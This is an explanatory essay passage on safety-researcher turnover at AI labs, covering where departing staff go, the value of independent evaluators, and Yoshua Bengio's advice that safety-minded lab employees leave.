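Speed and turnover are also hard to separate because speed can cause turnover. Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If speed also makes labs less safe, a researcher comparing them would find that those with more departures were less safe, even if the departures themselves did not reduce safety.

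### Where the leavers go

Turnover that harms one lab may benefit another organisation. Before OpenAI hired them, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a rival lab, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. All three brought skills from those jobs to OpenAI. Apollo is now one of the organisations that OpenAI allows to assess its models, so OpenAI may still be benefiting from Balesni's earlier work there.

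Staff turnover helps safety most when people move to organizations that are short of expertise. An experienced tester who leaves a lab for a small evaluator could be more useful to the public there, because the evaluator can examine several companies' models and has no product launch of its own at stake. Moving from one lab to another mostly shifts expertise between companies, and people who leave the field stop using theirs for safety work.

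Safety-minded people now seem to be leaving in greater numbers, including from the labs with the best retention. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind and Joe Benton from Anthropic, who all left after Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Five or six people could be a large part of a small research group, even if they are few among thousands of employees.

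In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, advised people at the leading AI companies who put safety first to leave. If enough of them did, the labs might struggle to test their models and have to slow down, and outside evaluators and governments would have many more experts to hire. But the labs might instead carry on at the same speed with staff who worried less about safety. Outsiders would then know more about AI safety in general but less about what was happening inside the companies, because even an evaluator with good access sees only what a lab agrees to show.

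Whether to take Bengio's advice should depend on what a person's objections achieve. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives changed nothing internally, and their warning had more effect after the Times published it. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a launch. If they had all resigned in August, their replacements would have had a few weeks to learn the tests, and might have missed the problem or lacked the standing to make others take it seriously.
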